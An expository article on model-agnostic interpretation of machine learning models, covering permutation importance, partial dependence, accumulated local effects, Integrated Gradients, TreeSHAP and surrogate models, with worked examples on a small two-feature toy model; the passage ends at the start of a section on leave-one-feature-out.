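# Model-agnostic interpretation of machine learning models: what it covers, where it fails, and the methods built for other kinds of model

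## Black-box models and the kinds of interpretation

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The resulting model may be very accurate and still be unreadable to the people who use it. Interpretable machine learning, also known as explainable AI, is the field of research that tries to make such models understandable. In one family of its methods, called model-agnostic methods, an analyst changes the inputs to a trained model and observes the outputs, without reading the numbers stored inside it. Researchers designed most of these methods for supervised learning.

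### Supervised learning

Supervised learning starts from labelled examples, each of which pairs a list of features with a target. Features are components of the input that can change separately, such as age or income. The target is the value the model should predict, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. A training algorithm searches a set of candidate functions for one whose predictions are close to the targets, using a loss to measure how far off they are. For numerical targets, a common loss is the squared difference between prediction and target.

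Molnar (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, states the aim of training formally. An unknown process generates pairs (X, Y) of features and target. Training searches for the function f with the lowest risk, the expected loss E[L(Y, f(X))] over the data that process can generate. The result is the prediction function, a fixed rule that turns an input into an output. Running it once on a chosen input is called a query.

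Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because the process is unknown. Practitioners estimate it by holding back some of the examples as test data and averaging the loss over those. The training examples would underestimate the risk, since the algorithm has already fitted the function to them. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) describes two early cases from his consulting work for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the first, he and his colleagues tried to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. They trained on five years of records and tested on the following two, and the project failed because the final model raised too many false alarms. In the second, the task was to detect chlorine in a chemical compound from its mass spectrum, with 25,000 compounds for training and 5,000 for testing. A decision tree,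 which is a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction, reached 95 percent accuracy.

Breiman concluded that models should be judged by their accuracy on test sets. That is a good criterion for prediction, but a model can meet it for bad reasons. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives several examples. One classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the photographs. Another model, trained to detect whales, relied on artifacts in the audio files. Neither flaw lowered the test score, presumably because the test data contained the same accidental clues as the training data. Finding such flaws requires examining how the model uses its features.

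### A model small enough to know completely

A very small model makes the later methods easier to follow. It has two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and its prediction function is

f = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2.

Two yes-or-no features allow only four inputs, so the whole behaviour of the model fits in a table.

| x1 | x2 | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

The term 2·x1·x2 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Switching x2 from 0 to 1 adds nothing when x1 is 0 and adds 2 when x1 is 1. Switching x1 from 0 to 1 adds 3 when x2 is 0 and 5 when x2 is 1. So even with a known formula, there is no single measure of how much x2 matters unless we specify the input or which inputs to average over.

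Four queries would be enough to recover this table without seeing the formula. But with 30 yes-or-no features there are more than a billion possible inputs, and with continuous features such as income there are infinitely many. An analyst of a realistic model can therefore query only a sample of inputs and has to summarise the answers, and every summary leaves out some information.

### Two meanings of "black box"

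A black box is a model that people cannot see into. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated for any person to follow, as deep neural networks tend to be, from proprietary models, which their owners keep secret, however simple they are. Some models are both complicated and proprietary.

If a complicated model is open to inspection, the analyst at least knows which variables it uses and what form it has, and can run it as often as the budget allows. The analyst may not be able to run a secret model at all. Model-agnostic methods therefore suit the complicated kind, and they help with the secret kind only when the owner permits queries. The toy model above would be a black box of the secret kind if a company sold its predictions and hid the formula, though any customer who could choose the inputs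 could work out the formula by buying four predictions. Rudin points out that this gives a company that wants to protect a simple model a perverse incentive to make it complicated.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in US parole and bail decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested after release. She cites evidence that COMPAS is secret but not complicated. Elsewhere in the same article, she treats it as an example of an overly complicated model because it uses more than 130 factors. Outsiders have trouble telling whether such a model is a black box because it is complicated or only because it is secret.

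Breiman used "black box" in yet another sense, to mean nature, which takes in the conditions of the world and returns outcomes. A model is an attempt to imitate it. He warned that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's, and this warning still applies. If a model predicts more illness for people who own umbrellas, an interpretation method can correctly report that owning an umbrella raises the prediction, even if it doesn't cause illness.

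### Four distinctions

The field has no agreed definition of interpretability. One proposal that Molnar discusses defines it as how consistently a person can predict the model's result. He finds this measurable but narrow, because a ranking of features by importance is informative about the model even though no one could predict an output from it. In practice, researchers classify methods by how they work and what they produce, mainly using four distinctions set out in *Methods Overview*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook.

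An analyst can restrict the training algorithm to functions that people can read, such as a decision tree with three questions, so that the model is interpretable by design. The analyst can also train any model and explain it afterwards ("post-hoc"), which is necessary for a neural network with millions of weights. Whether high-stakes decisions should rely on models that need post-hoc explanation is disputed, and that dispute belongs in the discussion of linear regression and related models.

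Interpretation methods applied after training can be model-agnostic or model-specific. A model-agnostic method only needs to query the model with inputs and observe its outputs, so it applies to any model that accepts the same inputs. For example, shuffling the values of one feature and measuring how much the error grows works on both neural networks and decision trees. A model-specific method uses parameters, gradients or structure that only some models have. The Gini importance of a random forest is calculated from the splits inside its trees, so it can't be calculated for a model without splits.

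Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. In the toy model, at the input x1 = 1, x2 = 1, switching x2 off lowers the output from 5 to 3, so the local effect of x2 is 2. When x1 = 0, x2 has no effect, so its average effect over the two values of x1, in equal proportion, is 1. Both numbers are correct, but the global average doesn't match the effect in any single case.

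A feature effect describes how the prediction changes as a feature's value changes, while feature importance describes how much the feature matters to the model's accuracy or to the variation in its predictions. For example, "predicted risk rises with age" describes an effect, and "shuffling the ages doubles the model's error" describes an importance. An effect has a direction and often a shape, such as a rise that levels off at sixty, whereas an importance is a single number that would be the same if predicted risk fell with age just as steeply. Molnar notes that the two are nearly the same for explanations of single predictions, because a local importance is often just the absolute value of a local effect.

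These categories are useful, but they overlap. Logistic regression, which predicts probabilities from a weighted sum of features, usually counts as interpretable by design, yet an analyst has to compute further quantities after training to say how much a feature changes the probability. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, usually count as black boxes. But if each tree makes only one split, the sum separates into one readable curve per feature.

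### From least squares to model-agnostic methods

Readable models are much older than machine learning. Legendre published the method of least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression, in 1805. Gauss, who claimed to have had the method first, followed in 1809 with a treatment in terms of probability. Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, argues, though not conclusively, that Gauss probably had it well before Legendre but failed to communicate it to his contemporaries. The statistical tradition that grew from Legendre's and Gauss's work, as Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) describe it in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, restricts the model in advance, which makes it readable. A linear regression is always a weighted sum, so each weight has its own meaning.

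In the second half of the 20th century, machine learning researchers instead developed algorithms that search through much more flexible functions and keep whichever predicts best on held-out data. Breiman guessed in 2001 that 98 percent of statisticians still assumed a form for the process behind the data, while 2 percent treated the process as unknown and looked only for accurate predictions. He sided firmly with the minority. Because machine learning used such flexible functions, the fitted function often had no parts a person could interpret separately.

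Some researchers were already trying to get around that problem by querying the model. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Such a tree is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to the predictions of a complicated one. TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions. It then grows the tree one question at a time, extending the branch that seems to offer the greatest gain in agreement with the network. An ordinary tree-building algorithm runs short of examples as the branches divide, but TREPAN can generate new inputs that satisfy all the conditions along a branch and have the network label them, so that each question is based on at least 1,000 cases. It draws each feature's value separately from its distribution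 in the training data, which is convenient but can produce combinations that no real case would have.

Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on four problems, including heart disease and the voting records of members of Congress. They measured accuracy, the share of test cases that the tree classified correctly, and fidelity, the share on which the tree agreed with the network. On the heart data, the network was right in 84.5 percent of cases, the TREPAN tree in 81.8 percent, and a tree trained directly on the data by the standard algorithm C4.5 in 71.0 percent. Fidelity ranged from 85.7 percent, on a DNA task, to 95.9 percent. On the DNA task, the tree agreed with the true labels more often (87.6 percent) than with the network, which shows that a surrogate can predict fairly well and still be a mediocre explanation of the model.

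TREPAN used the network only "as a black box to answer queries", and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it could also extract trees from other opaque models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. This was already the central idea of model-agnostic interpretation, but they ran TREPAN only on networks with at most one hidden layer, so the claim of generality rested on the design more than on experiments.

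The best-known importance measure was developed for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data. Breiman, who invented random forests, called them "impenetrable" to simple interpretation. To find out which variables a forest relied on, he took the examples that each tree had not seen in training, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and recorded how much the forest's error rose (*Random Forests*, 2001). He tried this on a forest that predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one particular issue tripled the error. A forest trained on that issue alone misclassified 4.3 percent of the members, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

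The result was less clear for his diabetes data, where variable 2 ranked as the most important and variable 8 as the second. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7 percent. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4 percent, while adding the lower-ranked variable 6 reduced it to 26.4 percent. Variable 8 carried some of the same information as variable 2. A high importance score therefore showed that the trained forest relied on a variable, not that a new forest would predict worse without it.

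Breiman's procedure used the examples left out of each tree, which are specific to forests, but the shuffling requires only predictions and true labels, so later researchers applied it to models of every kind. Demand for such tools grew after 2012, when a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition challenge and highly accurate but unreadable models became popular. Molnar and colleagues date the field's take-off to around 2015, based on Google searches and the number of papers using its keywords. Many model-agnostic methods followed, along with methods specific to neural networks and tree ensembles.

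Model-agnostic methods appealed partly for practical reasons. Machine-learning teams routinely train several kinds of model on the same data and keep the most accurate. An explanation tied to one kind becomes useless when the team switches to another, and it gives no common scale for comparing the candidates. As Molnar observes, an analyst cannot directly compare the coefficients of a logistic regression with the splits of a decision tree, but can shuffle the values of the same feature in both and compare how much each model's performance drops.

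## What makes a method model-agnostic

Model-agnostic methods use only queries to the model and any data the analyst already has. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) define the term by this limit on access in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), a position paper in favour of the approach, mentions two techniques that work within the limit. An analyst can fit a readable model to the predictions, as TREPAN did, or change the inputs and see how the predictions change.

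If a method uses only a model's outputs, it must give the same explanation for any two models that return the same output for every input, apart from sampling noise. This property is called implementation invariance. Some methods have this property even though they need access to more than the model's outputs, because their explanations still depend only on the prediction function. A method can therefore be judged by what access to the model it needs or by what its explanation depends on. The two tests usually agree, and methods are hard to classify when they don't.

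### Sampling, intervention, prediction, aggregation

Many model-agnostic methods are variations on one procedure. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the four steps of its title. The analyst samples the data, changes feature values in the sample, runs the model on the changed records, and combines the predictions into a number, a curve or a small model.

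Suppose an analyst has the toy model f = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 and ten records. Both features are 0 in four records and 1 in another four. Of the last two, one has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the other has x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. To see how the prediction depends on x1, the analyst sets x1 to 1 in all ten records, leaves x2 unchanged, and runs the model. The five records with x2 = 0 give 3, the other five give 5, and the average is 4. With x1 set to 0, the average is 0. These two averages are the partial dependence of f on x1.

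Changing a step produces a different method. Leaving out the averaging gives a separate curve for each record, called an individual conditional expectation. Permutation importance shuffles x1 instead of fixing it and computes a loss from the predictions, so it also needs the true labels. To estimate a marginal effect, the analyst moves a continuous feature by a small amount h in each direction and calculates the slope as (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / (2h), which makes it possible to approximate a gradient using only queries to the model.

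LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) matches the scheme less neatly. It generates inputs around the one to be explained, gives nearby ones more weight, and fits a small linear model to the predictions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) says it does this "without making any assumptions about f". Scholbeck and colleagues count the fitting as aggregation because it condenses many predictions into one function. That stretches the word, and if aggregation can include training another model, the scheme excludes rather little. They present the scheme as common to all model-agnostic techniques, while Molnar's later thesis claims it only for most of them, which seems right. *Methods Overview* also lists prototypes as model-agnostic, and an analyst can find these representative data points without changing any inputs.

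### Removing a feature from a model that needs it

The intervention step requires a difficult decision about how to imitate a feature's absence. To measure what x2 contributes, we would like to run the model without it, but most models can't make a prediction with a value missing. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods imitate the absence of features, and that three choices define each method.

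One choice is how to remove features. The method needs a function F(x_S) that makes a prediction from any subset S of the features and ignores the values of the rest. With all features present, F normally equals f. The original model doesn't determine F for smaller subsets, so the method's designer has to choose a convention. At the input x1 = 1, x2 = 1, where the toy model predicts 5, three common conventions give three different answers.

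| Replacement for x2 | Prediction without x2 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 2 |
| Values of x2 from all ten records | 4 | 1 |
| Values of x2 from the five records with x1 = 1 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The last two rows show marginal and conditional removal. They differ because x1 and x2 usually have the same value in the data, so x2 is mostly 1 when x1 is 1. Each of the three contributions is correct under its own convention.

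Some conventions don't fully remove the feature. Blurring an image leaves large objects such as mountains recognisable. LIME's version for tables replaces a discrete value with one that must differ from the original, so if x2 is a yes-or-no feature, "removing" x2 = 1 always produces x2 = 0. Covert and colleagues conclude that neither technique removes features completely, because the output still depends on the values that were meant to be withheld.

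The designer must also choose the explanation target, a number u(S) for each subset S of features. It can be the prediction or a loss, and a feature can raise the prediction while making it less accurate. Suppose the true value at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 is 4. Under marginal removal, x2 raises the prediction from 4 to 5 and the squared error from 0 to 1.

The remaining choice is how to summarise u. Permutation importance and several other methods compare the full set of features with the set lacking one feature. One can also start from no features and add one. Under marginal removal, the toy model's average prediction over the ten records is 2.3. Fixing x2 at 1 raises it to 2.5, so x2 now contributes 0.2 instead of 1. Shapley values average such contributions over all subsets of the other features. Other methods return a small set of influential features without scores.

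The choices are largely independent, so researchers can recombine them. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the extended version of the paper, Covert, Lundberg and Lee built and compared more than 60 new methods by mixing the parts of old ones. The framework does not define model-agnosticism, however. Some of its 26 methods use the internal structure of a decision tree, and some train a new model for each subset of features. Marginal effects need only queries to the model, but they fall outside the framework because they change a feature slightly without removing it.

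### What the methods take for granted

Both schemes assume that the model is a fixed function of separate features, that its output is numerical, and that data are available. These conditions usually hold in supervised learning, so they are easy to overlook there.

If the function isn't fixed, the difference between two outputs no longer measures the effect of changing the input. Suppose the toy model added a random amount between −1 and 1 to each output. Queries at x2 = 1 and x2 = 0, with x1 = 1 in both, could differ by 0 to 4, although the real effect is 2. Averaging repeated queries solves this, but it takes more queries, and the explanation then describes the model's expected output. Averaging doesn't help if the model learns from each query or remembers earlier ones, because each query then changes the model.

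The method also has to be able to change each feature separately. Many datasets encode a category such as region as several yes-or-no columns, with exactly one yes per person. Shuffling a single column creates records of people who live in two regions or in none, and the model still returns predictions for them. Treating the columns as one feature avoids this. In images, one pixel rarely matters by itself, so methods often change whole patches instead. In both cases, the explanation depends on what the analyst chooses to count as a feature.

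Methods that subtract or average a model's outputs need those outputs to be numbers. For a classifier, analysts usually explain the probability of one class, or its log-odds. If the model returns only a label, they can code it as 0 or 1, but this hides much of the model's behaviour. Suppose a bank approves a loan whenever the toy model's output is at least 3. The decision then depends entirely on x1, so a method given only the decisions will find no effect of x2. For a model that generates text or images, someone has to choose a number to represent the output, and the explanation is then about that number. Counterfactual explanations can work with labels alone, because they are based on the smallest change to an input that changes the label.

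Finally, most methods need background data to draw replacement values from. Someone who buys predictions over the internet may have none. They can always use zeros instead, but zero can be a meaningful value (an income of zero, a black pixel), and in the table above, using zero gave x2 five times the contribution that conditional removal did. An analyst who has data must still decide whom it should represent. For a fraud detector, *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) suggests using current customers as a stand-in for future ones.

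According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), by researchers at the lender Discover Financial Services, the mean squared error of marginal Shapley estimates is typically inversely proportional to the number of background records, but each extra record requires more queries. Computing marginal removal exactly for every subset of d features takes 2^d queries for each pair of an explained prediction and a background record. With 10 features, 100 predictions and 100 background records, that is about ten million queries, so practical methods sample the subsets.

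### Levels of access

"Model-agnostic" and "model-specific" name the two ends of a range. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a proposal for describing explanation methods in a common form, notes that more detailed classifications already record a method's access to the model separately from this distinction.

| What the analyst needs | Examples | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for chosen inputs | Partial dependence, permutation importance, LIME | Any fixed function that accepts the inputs |
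| Gradients of the output with respect to the inputs | Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients | Differentiable models |
| Activations, weights or internal structure | Features learned by a neuron, Gini importance | One family of models |
| The learning algorithm and the chance to retrain | Leave-one-feature-out | Any model whose training the analyst can repeat |
| The original training examples | Tracing a prediction to influential examples | Models with available training records |

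The rows run roughly from the least demanding kind of access to the most, but having one kind doesn't guarantee having those above it. Someone who downloads a published neural network can read every weight and compute every gradient, and may still have no access to its training data. A company's analysts may be able to retrain a model with software whose internals they never inspect. The kind of output also matters, since a full set of class probabilities supports methods that a label alone does not.

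### Integrated Gradients

A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. Neural-network software computes it quickly, so it is an obvious candidate for scoring features, but it can be zero for a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

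Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line between them. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The toy model can serve as an example if its formula also applies to values between 0 and 1. Take both features at 0 as the baseline and both at 1 as the input, so that x1 and x2 both equal α along the line. The gradient for x1 is 3 + 2α, which integrates to 4. For x2 it is 2α, which integrates to 1. The scores add up to 5, exactly the difference between the outputs at the two ends. This property, called completeness, holds for any function that is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere.

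Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equal steps, using the formula in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020). For the toy model, ten steps give 4.1 and 1.1, and a hundred steps give 4.01 and 1.01. Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 gradient calls.

Integrated Gradients works as well on a logistic regression as on a neural network, because its formula doesn't refer to layers or weights, though Carrillo and colleagues classify it as a method for neural networks. It also satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that two models that compute the same function get the same scores, because a gradient depends only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a network's output score backwards through its layers, do not satisfy it. They replace gradients with differences over finite steps. The chain rule makes a gradient the same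 whatever the intermediate layers are, but it fails for these differences, so the scores can depend on how the network computes the function.

An analyst without gradient access could still approximate Integrated Gradients by querying the model. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, this would take 400,000 to 6 million queries, at two per pixel for each of 20 to 300 steps. Gradient access makes the method practical but doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

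But Integrated Gradients fails on some models. A decision tree's prediction jumps at its thresholds and is flat between them, so its gradient is 0 wherever it is defined, and every feature scores 0. Features with only two possible values cause a subtler problem, because the scores depend on how the model behaves at values such as x2 = 0.5, which no record can have. The function 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2² agrees with the toy model on all four valid inputs, yet its scores are about 3.67 and 1.33 instead of 4 and 1.

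### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP raises the opposite difficulty because it is a model-specific algorithm, which reads decision trees, for estimating Shapley values, which make sense for any model. One of its two versions, the interventional one, uses background data and the structure of the trees to compute the same quantity that an analyst could estimate with queries alone, but much faster.

The path-dependent version needs no background data. When it reaches a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and averages them according to how many training examples took each one. This makes the answer depend on the layout of the tree. Two trees that both compute the toy model exactly, trained on the ten records, are enough to show it. Tree A splits on x1 first, and on x2 only where x1 = 1. Tree B splits on x2 first and then on x1. For the input with both features at 1, the Shapley values are:

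| Method | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal by queries, either tree | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree A | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree B | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Each row adds up to 2.7, the gap between the prediction of 5 and the average of 2.3. Tree A makes x1 eight times as important as x2 and tree B makes them equal, even though the two trees give the same output for every input. Tree A gives 4.6 with x2 removed, which matches conditional removal, and 2.5 with x1 removed, which matches marginal removal. Tree B matches marginal removal when x2 is removed and conditional removal when x1 is removed.

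Liu and colleagues prove that such pairs of trees exist and that more data doesn't necessarily remove the discrepancy. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives an example in which two trees make the same predictions but have different top-ranked features over a non-negligible share of the data. This matters to lenders, because US law requires them to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes TreeSHAP, among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance. That is true of SHAP values defined by marginal or conditional removal, but not of path-dependent TreeSHAP.

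Liu and colleagues also mention applying fast tree algorithms to other kinds of model by training a tree-based surrogate on the original model's predictions and explaining the surrogate. This can be done with any model that accepts queries, but the surrogate's errors carry over into the explanation.

### Agnostic with respect to a class of models

Leave-one-feature-out deletes a feature, retrains the model and records how much the loss grows. It works with any learning algorithm and doesn't read parameters, and both *Methods Overview* and Carrillo and colleagues classify it as model-agnostic. But it can't be run on a finished model that can only be queried. Its result also compares two models instead of describing one, and for that reason Scholbeck and colleagues consider a related measure based on refitting unhelpful for evaluating a single model.

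Shuffling a feature and retraining without it give different results on the ten records. Suppose the true values equal the toy model's outputs, so its error is 0. Shuffling x2 raises the mean squared error to 1 on average. If the analyst instead drops x2 and retrains, the best new model predicts 4.6 when x1 = 1 and 0 otherwise. Its error is only 0.32, because x1 carries some of the same information as x2. Breiman's diabetes data had the same pattern.

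Other methods are called model-agnostic even though they work on only one family of networks. The GNNExplainer paper uses the term because its method works on any graph neural network, a kind of network whose input is a set of linked nodes, but the method cannot explain a model that takes a table of ages and incomes.

These cases are easier to sort if we define model-agnosticism relative to a class of models. A method is agnostic with respect to a class if it runs on every model in the class, uses only the access that all of them offer, and gives the same answer for any two that compute the same function. Partial dependence is then agnostic with respect to all fixed functions that take the same features and return a number, and Integrated Gradients is agnostic with respect to differentiable models. Path-dependent TreeSHAP isn't agnostic even with respect to decision trees. Leave-one-feature-out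 is agnostic with respect to learning algorithms rather than fixed functions.

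## Describing a model over a whole dataset

Global methods summarise a model's behaviour across a dataset as a curve or score for each feature, or as a simpler model. Two methods can give different results for the same model and both be correct, because they measure different quantities. Suppose the four possible inputs of the toy model f = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 are equally likely, so x1 and x2 are independent.

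### Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001. For x1, it plots

PD(x1) = E[f(x1, X_rest)],

where X_rest stands for the other features and the average runs over their values in the data. Partial dependence on x1 runs from 0 to 4, as it did for the ten records. Setting x2 to 0 gives predictions of 0 and 3, which average 1.5, and setting it to 1 gives 0 and 5, which average 2.5.

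The rise of 1 is the average effect of x2, but no single record has an effect of 1. The individual conditional expectation curves for x2 are flat at 0 where x1 = 0 and rise from 3 to 5 where x1 = 1. If a feature doesn't interact with the others, its individual curves are all parallel and the partial dependence curve has the same shape.

Averaging can cancel out an effect. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) generated 1,000 records in which the target has a slope of −5 in X2 when a third feature is negative and +5 otherwise, then fitted boosted trees to the data. Partial dependence on X2 was nearly flat, as if X2 had no effect, while the curves for individual records split into a rising group and a falling group.

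They found a milder version in real data on house prices around Boston. A random forest's average curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, but for some districts the predicted price rose with age. They shifted every district's curve to start at zero to make such differences visible. The shifted curves differed by up to 14 percent of the full price range. Colouring them by the number of rooms suggested that home size explained the difference, since predicted prices rose with age in districts with larger homes and fell in the others.

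All these curves describe the model, so they are only as good a guide to the data as the model is. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) fitted three models to data with a curved relationship. A linear regression gave straight partial dependence lines, and an overfitted random forest gave jagged ones. A support vector machine, which had low error on both training and test data, gave the curves closest to the true ones.

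### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence pairs each value of a feature with every record, including records where that value would never occur. Suppose a model computes f = x1·x2, and in the data x1 and x2 are always equal and spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of x2 is 0.5, so partial dependence on x1 is the straight line 0.5·x1. Its value at x1 = 0.1 is based partly on inputs such as x1 = 0.1, x2 = 0.9, which resemble no real record. For real records, the prediction is x1², which rises slowly at first and then faster.

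One could instead average only the predictions for records whose x1 is close to the chosen value. This gives x1², but the result includes the effect of x2, which rises with x1, as if it were an effect of x1. If the model were f = x2 and ignored x1, this average would still rise with x1.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects to avoid both problems. The method averages small changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves, and then adds the changes up:

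ALE(x1) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | X1 = z] dz − constant,

where z runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x1, and the constant makes the curve average zero over the data. For f = x1·x2, the derivative with respect to x1 is x2, which equals z for the records with x1 = z. Integrating z gives x1²/2, up to the constant. The curve for x2 has the same form, and the two together add up to the x² that the model predicts along the line where the data lie.

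In practice, the analyst needs no derivatives, so the method works for decision trees. The analyst divides the range of x1 into intervals, in this example four of equal width. For the records with x1 between 0.25 and 0.5, the analyst queries the model with x1 set to 0.5 and again with x1 set to 0.25, then averages the differences. The mean of x2 in this interval is 0.375, so the average difference is 0.25 × 0.375, or about 0.094. The four intervals contribute 0.031, 0.094, 0.156 and 0.219, and their running total reaches 0.5 at x1 = 1, which matches the value of x1²/2 there.

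Apley tested the method on 200 records scattered closely around the line x1 = x2, with x1 + x2² as the target. A decision tree with 100 leaves overestimated the target in the corner where x1 is low and x2 is high, because it had no data there. This made the partial dependence curve for x1 far too high at low values of x1, while the accumulated curve stayed close to the truth. He then added noise to the target and trained neural networks on 50 new datasets. In cross-validation, the networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, but on many of the datasets their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be much use, while the accumulated curves were close to the true effects on all 50.

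Accumulated local effects also need fewer model queries than partial dependence. They take two per record, however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points takes 50.

Accumulated local effects still use impossible inputs when two features are exactly equal, because even a small change to one of them alone makes them differ. Models that compute x1² and x1·x2 would then be equally accurate, but their accumulated curves for x1 would be x1² and x1²/2, respectively. Apley's examples don't include exactly equal features. Accumulated local effects can also miss interactions. When features are independent, the curves have the same shape as partial dependence, so for the toy model they also show a rise of 1 for x2 and don't show that x2 matters only when x1 is 1. For f = x1·x2 with correlated, normally distributed features, partial dependence is flat and the accumulated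 curve is a parabola. Apley calls the debate over which is more meaningful "largely academic", because neither curve should be read without a plot of both features together when the interaction is so strong.

### Global surrogate models

A global surrogate imitates the whole prediction function, as TREPAN's trees did. For a model with numerical output, the analyst chooses a readable class, such as linear models or short trees, and finds the member g of that class with the smallest E[(f(X) − g(X))²]. A common measure of fidelity is then

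R² = 1 − E[(f(X) − g(X))²] / Var(f(X)),

which is 1 for a perfect imitation and 0 for a surrogate that always gives the average prediction.

The best linear surrogate for the toy model is g = −0.5 + 4·x1 + x2. It misses each of the four predictions by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The predictions have a variance of 4.5, so R² is about 0.94. But the surrogate gives x2 an effect of 1 everywhere, when the real effect is 0 or 2, depending on x1. A tree that splits on x1 and then, where x1 = 1, on x2 reproduces the model exactly. A high R² therefore shows that the surrogate's predictions are close to the model's on average, but the surrogate can still have the wrong structure.

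Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* that using a surrogate to learn about the world requires the original model to fit the data well and the surrogate to fit the model well. Their example is LIME's local surrogate, but the point applies equally to a global surrogate.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance generalises the shuffling procedure that Breiman devised for random forests. Its formula is the rise in expected loss:

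PI_j = E[L(Y, f(X_j′, X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

Here X_j′ is a value of feature j drawn independently of the rest of the record. Shuffling is random, so analysts usually repeat it and average the results.

Suppose the toy model predicts without error. A redrawn x1 differs from the original half the time. When it does, the prediction is off by 3 if x2 = 0 and by 5 if x2 = 1, so the squared error is 9 or 25, with an average of 17. The average over all cases is half of that, so the importance of x1 is 8.5. A redrawn x2 also differs half the time, but the prediction changes only if x1 = 1, and then by 2. The average squared error is 2 when x2 differs and 1 over all cases, so the importance of x2 is 1.

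Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two losses instead of subtracting them. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss. The ratio conveniently has no units, but it depends on how noisy the target is. If the target were the toy model's output plus noise with a variance of 1, the ratios would be 9.5 for x1 and 2 for x2. With a noise variance of 10, the same model would have ratios of 1.85 and 1.1. The ratio is undefined if the model makes no errors.

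### Twenty features of pure noise

Permutation importance can be zero for a feature that strongly influences the predictions. Molnar, König and colleagues showed this by simulating 20 independent features and a target unrelated to any of them, then training boosted trees with XGBoost's default settings. The best possible model would have predicted the average target every time, but the trees had few training records and fitted accidental patterns in them.

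On test data, permutation importance found none of the 20 features relevant. SHAP importance, which averages the size of each feature's contribution to individual predictions, showed that the model relied on several of them.

Both results are right. Shuffling a feature changes individual predictions, but the features are independent, so the shuffled records follow the same distribution as the originals, and so do the predictions. Since the target is unrelated to every feature, the expected loss stays the same for any model. SHAP importance doesn't use the target, so it counts every change in the predictions, whether or not the change improves accuracy.

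Molnar and colleagues conclude that the measure should depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to know which features help to predict new cases should use a measure based on loss on test data. A lender who wants to know whether a model's scores depend on postcode needs a measure based on the predictions, because that dependence affects applicants even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

### Retraining without a feature

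Leave-one-feature-out compares the original model f with a model f₋ⱼ retrained without feature j:

LOFO_j = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

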